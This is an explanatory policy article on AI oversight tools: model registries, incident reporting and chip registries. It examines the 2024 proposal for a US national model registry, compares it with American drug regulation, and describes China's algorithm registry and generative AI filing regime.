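# Model registries, incident reporting and chip registries as foundations of AI oversight

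## What the three tools record and why they are said to come first

Governments can use model registries, incident reporting and chip registries to find out what is happening in artificial intelligence. A model registry is a government database of AI models, systems or algorithms, to which developers must submit specified information. Incident reporting means submitting reports to an authority or a shared database about harm involving an AI system, or behaviour that could have led to harm. A chip registry records who owns each high-end AI chip and where it is, and is updated when the chip changes hands.

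These tools give governments what policy writers call "regulatory visibility", which is knowledge of which models, developers and computing resources exist and what risks they carry. Governments had little of it in 2024, when *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) observed that they had to rely on whatever developers chose to volunteer. The paper focuses on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, among others, concluded that registries and reports have to come before mandatory safety tests, licences or liability rules. Part of that conclusion is plainly right, but how much of the rest holds depends on what "before" means.

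### Models, events and hardware

An entry in a model registry usually gives the model's purpose, its size and the main features of its algorithm, according to Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that compares AI laws. Some registries also require benchmark scores, a description of hazards or a safety assessment, and most require the entry before the public can use the model. Software engineers also use the term "model registry" for a company's private catalogue of its own training runs, which has no part in regulation.

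A registry entry describes a model as its developer understands it on the day of filing, while incident reports record what happens afterwards. Convergence Analysis' *AI Incident Reporting* (2024) counts unexpected events, malfunctions and adverse effects of deployed systems as incidents, from privacy breaches to biased decisions. The reports help developers and regulators find patterns, trace the causes and correct them before the same failure recurs. Some of the most useful reports concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2024, Convergence Analysis found no scheme for collecting near misses in AI. It expected the United States, the European Union and China all to have mandatory reporting of severe incidents by 2026 or 2027.

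Chip registries cover only hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies sell them. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* envisages a registry that records each chip when it is made and every later transfer to a new owner. Such a registry can serve purposes unrelated to testing models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, proposed a chip registry with random inspections to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips reach buyers whom US export rules exclude. Convergence Analysis also had export controls in mind, but saw the registry as groundwork for later rules too, such as a limit on the computing power available to an organisation.

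These records are more useful together. An incident report may name only a product, so McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the incident database to the model registry to help identify the model behind it. A developer that keeps a model off the registry still needs chips, and officials could at least use a chip registry to see who owned enough of them. Even that is a weak clue if the developer rents its computing from a cloud company, because the registry would then list the cloud company as the owner.

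### Compute, thresholds, evaluations and audits

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. A common criterion is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of chip capacity, above which a legal duty applies.

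President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of each type, at 10^26 operations for models and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the threshold. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would need about 29 days.

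Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. But it is only a proxy for capability. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to sort models by tested capability, but judged the tests of 2024 inadequate. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that developers can also reach the frontier with better data and algorithms. A fixed threshold can therefore miss models it should catch. It can also catch safe models, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists the difficulty of filtering these out by compute among its main problems.

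An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check whether a model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, and whether a determined user can get past its refusals. An audit is an outside check that a developer has done what a law or its own policy requires. If the developer promised to run the weapons test before release, the auditor checks that it did and may repeat the test, so an audit can include evaluations. An evaluator needs access to the model, while an auditor needs the developer's records and a written rule or promise to check against.

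### The argument for visibility first

Anderljung and colleagues published an early and influential statement of the idea in July 2023. The two dozen authors worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, and at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that regulation of frontier models would need at least three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to make developers comply. They included registration and reporting because regulators who do not understand an industry, whether AI or any other, may aim at the wrong targets or choose remedies that fail or do damage.

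This position is more modest than later citations may suggest. The paper treats registration as one of several building blocks. It suggests that governments could start on registration and standards at the same time and reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. It also lists several ways for regulators to gain visibility, including voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, whistleblower protection and audits. If audits are one way for regulators to learn about a developer, regulators can hardly need complete visibility before they begin auditing.

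Convergence Analysis (2024) makes the stronger version of this claim in its May review of American, European and Chinese AI regulation. In the chapter on registries, it calls them a "foundational tool" on which governments will build further rules. The rules it lists are safety assessments before release, disclosure requirements, incident reports tied to specific models, civil liability for damage the models cause, and follow-up evaluations that could end with the authority disabling a model.

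Two arguments support that list. The first is that an authority can enforce a rule on a model only if it can identify the model and whoever is responsible for it. McKernon and colleagues illustrate this with company registration. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and a lawsuit or public enforcement action begins with serving those papers. The second argument is that once models have entries with comparable data, a legislature can attach duties to some of them, for example to all models above a given compute threshold or with a given biological capability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker version of this argument, that reports from developers would let policymakers design better-targeted rules.

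The enforcement argument is strongest where models are numerous or hidden. It was weaker for frontier models in 2024. McKernon and colleagues estimated that only a handful of laboratories could build them, and these laboratories announced their products publicly, so officials could have learned from the news which released models to test. But news reports would not reliably have included the amount of compute behind a model, or revealed models that were still in training or used only inside the company. *Certified Safe* treats unsanctioned internal use as a serious problem for any approval scheme, and a duty to report would give officials information about it that they could not easily get elsewhere.

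The argument is also somewhat circular. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have reasons to stay off a registry, such as avoiding further regulation, and that without penalties the registry may be neither accurate nor useful. So a registry meant to make enforcement possible needs enforcement itself, and the authority must learn of an unregistered model from some other source before it can punish the developer.

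Compulsory testing lacked more than a list of models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed. A year later *Certified Safe* made three urgent recommendations: better evaluation techniques, a specification of the conditions that make a model ready for release, and better ways to track and detect the use of compute. Only the third concerns visibility. Even with a perfect registry, a government could not assess the models listed in it without reliable tests.

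### What American drug regulation shows

Convergence Analysis compares model registries with the records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps on medicines. American drug rules today do run in the order that the argument needs. A company registers the plants where it makes drugs. To sell a new drug it submits evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and waits for approval. Once the drug is on the market, the company must report adverse events to the agency, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. The steps interlock, too. Registration identifies plants for inspection, according to FDA's *Requirements for Foreign and Domestic Establishment Registration and Listing for Human Drugs* (2016), and the agency may refuse to approve a new drug if an unregistered plant is going to make it. (For animal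 drugs the same rule is stricter: the agency will refuse.)

But Congress built the system in a different order. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* puts the deaths at over 100. Doctors in Oklahoma raised the alarm, an outside laboratory ran the first toxicity test, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But sales could begin after 60 days unless the FDA found the drug unsafe, according to a history from National Academies Press. Congress moved the burden of proof to the manufacturers in 1962, after thalidomide had caused limb defects in thousands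 of European children. The 1962 amendments also introduced the annual registration of drug plants. The duty to list every marketed product came with the Drug Listing Act of 1972, which FDA's *ANNEX B* summarises.

So reports of harm came first, then testing, and registration twenty-four years later. The 1938 law could work without a register of plants because any company that wanted to sell a new drug had to identify itself by applying to the agency. *Certified Safe* proposes the same approach for AI. A developer would need an authorisation before training a model above a large compute threshold, and its application would describe the model, the training timeline and the security measures. This scheme needs no earlier registry, but it does need a way to catch developers who never apply, so the proposal also calls for research on detecting large uses of compute.

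The precedent is therefore weak evidence that registration must come before testing, though it is fair evidence that regulators eventually want both. Convergence Analysis overstates its strength by counting clinical trials and monitoring after sale among the requirements of drug registries. In American law these are separate duties, introduced at different times.

A deeper weakness in the comparison is the difference between the products. A drug has a fixed composition. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a registered manufacturer files a list of its products with their labelling and, for some classes of drug, the quantity of each active ingredient. It reports material changes every June and December. A drug also has a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but the company may not promote it for them. Clinical trials make sense for such a product because they test the same tablet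 that pharmacies sell, against a named disease.

A general-purpose model has neither property. Other companies build it into products that its developer never planned, and the harm in an output can depend on context that nobody could foresee during development. The same writing skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. The model's abilities can also change after release, as users find better ways to use it or train it further. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. In March researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on training LLaMA further with the outputs of an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later work found that the result fell short of ChatGPT. Even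 so, by the end of March a registry entry from February would have described a model that Meta no longer controlled and that others had begun to turn into a different product. A registered drug plant remains the source of its product, but a model that has been copied no longer has a single source.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Advocates who call these tools prerequisites may mean any of three things. The tool may be legally required before a later step, as when the FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the plant that makes it is unregistered. It may be practically necessary because the authority needs the information for a later job and has no other way to get it. For example, an inspector cannot visit a plant without knowing where it is. Or the tool may be merely helpful. Adverse-event reports help the FDA decide which approved drugs need another look, but the agency can judge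 a new drug before any such report exists.

Each meaning calls for different evidence. A claim of legal priority depends on the text of the law. Practical necessity is harder to show because it depends on the alternatives. If officials can learn of a model from the developer's announcement, an application for approval or a whistleblower, they do not need a registry to find it. Helpfulness is easy to show, but it is a much weaker reason to say a tool must come first, because a government can go ahead without a tool that is merely helpful. A country's laws can provide for a registry and compulsory evaluations without linking them, and even if one came first, that does not show that the later one needed it.

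## The 2024 proposal for a national model registry

The proposal grew out of a short 2023 essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published it; and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They noted that governments depended on voluntary disclosure and that even AI companies could only guess what their rivals were building. They wanted developers of any model slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to confidentially report its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a national registry. Developers would keep the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

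The essay left most of the design open. McKernon and colleagues filled it in fourteen months later, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. They give the registry four aims:

- **Monitoring.** Officials would learn what the leading models can do, and could use figures on size and compute to forecast what the next ones might do.
- **Enforcement.** Besides identifying models and their developers, officials could spot breaches of existing law, such as export controls.
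- **New regulation.** Legislators could write rules for one group of models only, such as those with public weights.
- **Expertise in government.** Staff who read technical filings every week would learn to judge them, and other departments could draw on what they know.

Because of the last aim, the proposal calls for a government agency to run the registry itself. It cites Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft for the aviation regulator, as a warning against handing such work to outsiders.

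### Which models, and when

The authors offer a set of example thresholds. A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the words or pieces of words in which developers measure text.
- It has at least 10^12 active parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and some models use only a fraction of theirs at a time.
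- Its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or has proved able to make dangerous work in that field easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024 and include the next generation. The largest training set they knew of, used for Meta's Llama 3.1, had 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, about a sixth of the threshold. Existing models had not yet caused major harm, so a threshold just above them seemed low enough to give officials some warning.

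Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends the 2023 threshold on different grounds. She says it marked the limit of the government's knowledge, not an estimate of where danger begins. On her rationale, the threshold could eventually rise to the next generation of models once officials understand the current one, whereas a threshold based on danger has to fall because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the compute, and would not have to register it under the first threshold. McKernon and colleagues accept that the criteria will need continual revision.

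Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public. The proposal also discusses requiring registration earlier, as the United States does for pesticides, which companies must register before manufacturing them. But halfway through training, a developer cannot report the final compute or the results of safety tests, and many versions are never released. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and the public only ever used some of them.

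To spare developers a new filing for each version, the registry would group similar models into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability, or if it came out more than two years after the first registration (elsewhere the paper suggests three). Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Read literally, this would let a developer release four versions, each with 19 per cent more compute than the last, and double the total without a full entry. The twice-yearly update would limit this problem, because developers would have to confirm or correct their entries every six months whatever they had released. The paper argues that a year between updates would be too long for such a fast-moving field. It also rejects quarterly reports, which the US Bureau of Industry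 and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls, had just proposed, because they would be a constant burden and reveal little more.

### What developers would file

The simplest fields record the company's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, and the name and market status of each model. Officials can use these details to serve legal papers or to call the company when something goes wrong with a model.

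Figures on parameters, training data and compute would let officials compare a model with its rivals and apply any rule that has a threshold. Developers would also select the types of data they used from a list. If they selected genetic data, officials might consult a biosecurity specialist, while recordings of isolated voices might suggest a risk of impersonation. The paper's summary also lists the provenance of the data, but the detailed recommendation omits it for now because developers keep their sources secret and fear lawsuits over them. A short description of the architecture, the model's internal design, would help officials interpret the other figures, since a model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one.

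Openness affects what a regulator can do after release. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can cut off access. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so according to the proposal, open models may need stricter checks before release. The security field covers measures to protect the weights, data and code from theft. For hardware, developers would state the total speed of their computing clusters and name any cloud provider. They would not give the location of the buildings, because that could help saboteurs.

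The remaining fields concern the model's behaviour. Developers would describe its intended uses and any other uses they had found, and report the tests they had run. They would also say what they monitor after release, and at what point they would respond to a problem or notify the government. If a developer stayed silent after an incident, officials could hold it to what it had written.

### An entry for an invented model

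Suppose a company called Northgate is about to release a model called Heron 2. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Northgate's entry | What the authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, company number, emergency telephone | All of it, against the company register and with a call |
| Openness | Closed weights, code and data | Whether a public download exists |
| Parameters | 2 × 10^12 in total, 3 × 10^11 active | Nothing directly without access to the model |
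| Training data | 6 × 10^13 tokens of text and images, no biological data | Nothing directly without access to the data |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Whether it fits the other figures |
| Hardware | 40,000 rented chips, 4 × 10^19 operations per second at full speed | The rental, if the cloud provider cooperates |
| Security | Encrypted weights, access for 40 staff | Nothing without an inspection |
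| Evaluations | Good coding scores, "little help" with biological weapons, no test of self-copying | Coding scores, after release |
| Uses | Office work and programming | The main uses, after release |
| Monitoring | Misuse filter, notice to government within three days of a serious failure | Little until something goes wrong |

Heron 2 qualifies on compute alone. An official can check the compute figure using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. This gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26, which leaves a plausible 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster would need about 80 days, so the official could also ask the cloud company whether Northgate rented that many chips for that long.

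These checks would catch a careless lie, but not a consistent one from a company that owns its chips. The proposal also allows a 10 per cent error in reported compute. Northgate could stay within that margin, report a total of 0.99 × 10^26, just under the threshold, and conclude that it did not need to register.

The authority can confirm Northgate's address within minutes, but it has to rely on the company's own account of the most important matters, the security of the weights and the biological weapons test. Even a tester with access to the released product might learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards, because they would still be active during the test.

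### Enforcement through customers

McKernon and colleagues want to rely on the market for most enforcement. Businesses that use a qualifying model would have to check that it is on the registry, through a public search page or a digital certificate from the developer, much as employers check that new staff may legally work and banks check their customers' identities. A developer that failed to register would lose sales, and the state would need fewer inspectors. Customers who skipped the check would also face fines, though McKernon and colleagues see little point in pursuing every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

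Developers who do not register would also pay a fine, either a share of their annual turnover or a fixed daily amount. The paper does not specify the percentage. Its comparisons include European data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global turnover, and the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6 per cent of its turnover. A fixed sum would be hard to set because the same amount might ruin an academic team and be negligible for a large company.

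A business customer that checks the registry and finds no entry for a model cannot tell whether the developer is breaking the law or the model is too small to qualify, because the customer cannot measure training compute. The proposal anticipates that developers will give large customers contractual guarantees on this point, so the check depends on what the developer tells them.

Hadfield suggests extending the customer's duty by having software confirm a model's registration each time a business sends it a request. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly halt use of the model. This might work for models that run on the developer's own computers. But a business that has downloaded an open model sends no requests to the developer, and Hadfield leaves open whether it should have to check registration at all.

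### Test results without a pass mark

The 2024 proposal contains neither a licence, which determines who may do something, nor a mandatory safety standard, which determines how they must do it. McKernon and colleagues think both work well in mature industries, where regulators know which precautions reduce which risks. With AI tests still unreliable, a licence would have delayed products and angered developers without ensuring that the approved models were safe.

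Because the tests are weak, the proposal would have developers report which evaluations they ran, the methods and results, and any successful attempts to defeat the safeguards. It would not require any particular test. Officials could compare methods across companies and learn which ones reveal real dangers before making any of them compulsory.

The arrangement gives developers an incentive to test less, because one who tests thoroughly may hand the government a record of dangerous capabilities, while one who tests little files an almost empty form. Officials can learn something from an empty form, but it gives them no power to demand the missing test. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) suggests a partial remedy from medicine, in which developers could register their tests in advance, with the data and measures they plan to use. That would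 make it harder to run ten tests and report only the best three, but it would not address tests that the developer never planned.

### Can an agency run it?

Cuéllar, who had signed the 2023 essay, also co-wrote this more sceptical paper with ten others. Guha and colleagues examine four proposals for American AI regulation and find practical problems with each. Disclosure rules may require information that developers cannot collect. Registration criteria may not track risk. Licensing requires standards that hold however a model is used. Auditing can work, but it is expensive and needs independent auditors, of whom the industry has very few. Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned in a brief on the work that many of the concerns about licensing also applied to the other three proposals.

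Guha and colleagues take their most damaging evidence against registration from clinical trials. American law requires sponsors to record trial results in a federal database, and those who don't can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, but officials avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. So a duty to register can make reporting more honest, but large fines do little to guarantee compliance if officials don't impose them.

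They also fear that filings could overwhelm the authority, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held over 120,000 models. This worry applies less to the 2024 design, because almost none of those models would have met its threshold of 10^26 operations. A small expert office could manage a handful of entries and ask questions about each one.

Guha and colleagues would begin with incident reporting, which they think requires less technical capacity from the government. But like McKernon and colleagues, they see a registry as the way to identify the system behind a report.

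### Trade secrets and small developers

A registry would gather in one place much of what rival companies and foreign spies want to know. McKernon and colleagues propose to keep it confidential, with access only for approved officials. The public could find out only whether a model is registered. The proposal also leaves out the most sensitive details, such as exact designs and the location of data centres. This would limit the damage from a leak but not rule one out, and McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records. Because the registry would also omit the sources of training data, officials could not use it to look into copyright or privacy complaints.

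The proposal aims to limit the burden on small developers by setting a high threshold and asking mainly for information that developers already hold. It also urges regulators to be lenient with start-ups that later cross the threshold. This approach is convincing for general-purpose models in 2024, when only a few laboratories could afford 10^26 operations. It is less convincing for specialised models. Chips like Northgate's reach 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so 10^23 operations at 40 per cent efficiency would take about 70,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $140,000, which a well-funded university biology group could afford.

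The proposal gives open developers no exemption. Guha and colleagues warn that much of what outsiders know about large models comes from open research, so a registry that discouraged it could leave regulators knowing less. Filing a form once or twice a year seems unlikely to discourage open research, but later rules built on the registry might, especially if they held open developers responsible for what others do with their models.

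### When registration becomes a licence

McKernon and colleagues insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and that any licence should be a separate instrument. The 2024 version is separate from licensing as Guha and colleagues define it, because a registry officer records a completed form and does not review an application that could be refused.

But a registry can easily become a licensing scheme. Both McKernon and colleagues and Hadfield cite American pesticide registration as a precedent, while Guha and colleagues call the same scheme a licence under another name, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it. McKernon and colleagues hope that governments will require evaluations for registration once the evaluations are reliable. Since nobody could lawfully release a qualifying model without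 registering it, developers would then have to test each such model before release. If the authority could also refuse to register a model because of its results, the registry would be a licensing scheme. The power to suspend a registration, which Hadfield proposes, raises the same issue after release.

That may be a good outcome, and the 2023 essay called registration a foundation for licences where the public wanted them. But developers who fear licensing have reason to resist the registry now, whatever its first version contains. Their objection to licensing has political support in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order on voluntary model-sharing with federal evaluators expressly rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing.

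### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model for its own research, or to write its own software, without offering it to anyone. The 2023 essay's ban on using unregistered models may have covered this. The 2024 rule applies only when the public gets access, so the company would not have to file anything. Enforcement through customers would also fail, because the model would have no customers.

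McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. They reply that public access greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model, and that oversight during development would need far more government capacity and more cooperation from developers. They want governments to have that capacity in the long run. But waiting until release weakens the first of their four aims, because the country's most advanced model may be unreleased. To learn of it, officials would need a reporting duty that begins with training, like the one in the 2023 executive order.

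## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

China opened the first national registry in March 2022, more than two years before McKernon and colleagues published their proposal. Whether a service must be registered depends on its influence on the public, regardless of compute, so a company has to register a small model behind a popular app but not a huge model that only the company itself uses. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services have also had to complete a second, more demanding filing, in which officials test the model by asking it questions before launch.

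### Three sets of rules

In August 2021, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, and those that assign work, such as deliveries. According to Sheehan and Du's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), the CAC was mainly concerned with the spread of information, but the rules also dealt with monopolies and dangerous conditions for delivery drivers. Sheehan writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that face-swap apps, investigative journalists and ideas promoted by companies also shaped China's approach.

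The filing requirement applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", which the rules do not define. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) requires providers to file within 10 working days of starting the service. (Convergence Analysis gives the deadline as 10 days from publication, which is several days too short.) Providers must also report changes within 10 working days and closure within 20. If the filing materials are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. A service can therefore run lawfully for eight weeks before its registration is finished.

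A provider that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service, the only penalty that would matter to a company like Tencent, and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

In January 2023 the government extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, voices, images or video. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also apply the duty to companies that supply the technology to other services. App stores must check a service's filing and security assessment, and act against services that break the rules, for instance by removing them. McKernon and colleagues wanted business customers to do a similar check, but a few app stores are much easier to supervise than thousands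 of customers.

The third set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), came into force on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services that meet the same public-opinion test. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it.

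### What the registry shows the public

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Sheehan and Du found that most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, described a formula that an outsider could have guessed. It adds up scores for searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a coefficient for interaction.

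The registry's user manual showed that companies were telling officials more. They had to name every data set used for training, with its source, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. McKernon and colleagues left data sources out of their proposal. Companies also uploaded a security self-assessment, which stays confidential. Sheehan and Du could not tell how thorough it was, and the manual did not show the pages on algorithm strategy and risk prevention. They found no sign that companies had to hand over the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed they did.

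Officials may not have understood everything they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to the CAC using metaphors and simplified language.

### The second filing

On paper, the 2023 measures simply apply the existing filing to generative AI. In practice the CAC built a second procedure beside it, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in the spring of 2024. They described the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the new one as much harder. Their accounts sometimes conflicted, and the procedure kept changing, but it went roughly as follows:

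1. The provider completes the ordinary algorithm filing. For many products the process ends there.
2. If the product is open to the public, the provider begins the second filing with the CAC's provincial office. Some lawyers said that the CAC always initiates this step, others that companies can.
3. The provider tests its model and submits a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
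4. It creates accounts through which officials can test the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies for this.
5. If the CAC is dissatisfied, the provider adjusts the model and officials test it again. There is no formal point at which a model fails, so a company can be stuck at this step for a long time.
6. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it. Officials do not publish unsuccessful filings.

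Scholars disagree on whether this registration process amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many companies only have to register their assessments. It also quotes Sheehan, who thinks officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since the CAC can keep a product off the market because of its test results.

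### The questions and the pass marks

The technical requirements for the provider's own tests are public. A national standards committee issued the first version in February 2024, and CSET published it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard in force since 1 November 2025, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), keeps the same pass marks.

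Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the provider checks a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks the collected data, and finally tests the model:

| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
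| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risky questions and still pass. It cannot pass by refusing everything, because the last test includes questions on China's political system, history and culture. A general-purpose chatbot has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept.

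An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven violate personal rights, such as privacy or reputation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

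The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks, which concern values and discrimination, and 20 for each of the other 14. These per-risk minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on values and discrimination. The provider decides how to distribute the other 870.

The provider writes the questions and may also mark the answers, so it has an obvious incentive to be lenient. As a safeguard, the 2024 standard requires the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part to sign an in-house assessment, though one person may sign in two capacities. The standard also lets a provider report that it has missed a requirement if it explains why and sets out a plan to meet it. The official tests are therefore the more important check, but the CAC does not publish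 their questions or pass marks. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus on content.

The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, where the provider cannot monitor every exchange. The user must activate the service through an official channel. A safety module on the device then screens answers against keywords and stores logs, which the user can export or the device can upload when it is online. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven such services on mobile phones, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

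### How many services have filed

By August 2024, 190 generative AI models had completed the second filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports CAC figures of 446 new services in 2025 and 748 in total by the end of that year, which implies 302 at the end of 2024.

The CAC keeps a separate count of applications that call an already filed model, and providers register these applications with local regulators. There were 105 at the end of 2024 and 435 a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026. The CAC's next announcement, which Digital Policy Alert also summarises, added 72 services and 49 applications. These additions brought the totals to 868 services and 530 applications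 by the end of April 2026.

These totals exclude the older algorithm filing. Its first published lists had 30 recommendation algorithms in 2022 and 41 deep-synthesis entries in June 2023, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

It is harder to tell how many services should have filed but did not. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had filed. But academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. A CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. Some of these may have broken rules on content or labelling rather than the duty to file, so the number is a poor measure of how many services failed to file. It does suggest that the list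 of filed services covers only part of what Chinese users can find.

### Reporting incidents

China's AI rules require companies to report some problems, mainly with content. A recommendation service that discovers unlawful information must stop spreading it and inform the authorities. Deep-synthesis providers must also report false information made with their services. Under the 2023 measures, a generative AI provider must report illegal content and illegal activity by users, and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. None of the three sets of rules sets a deadline in hours or days for these reports, or creates a database that other developers could learn from.

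A separate set of rules covers cybersecurity. The CAC's draft of December 2023 sorted incidents into four levels of severity and required reports on the top three within one hour, as Convergence Analysis (2024) describes. An incident would qualify if it did any of the following:

- stopped critical infrastructure for more than 30 minutes, or its main function for more than two hours
- disrupted the life and work of more than 10 per cent of a city's people
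- affected water, power, heating, fuel or transport for more than 100,000 people
- caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $694,000

The CAC issued the final measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. Like the draft, they cover cybersecurity incidents rather than AI failures as such.

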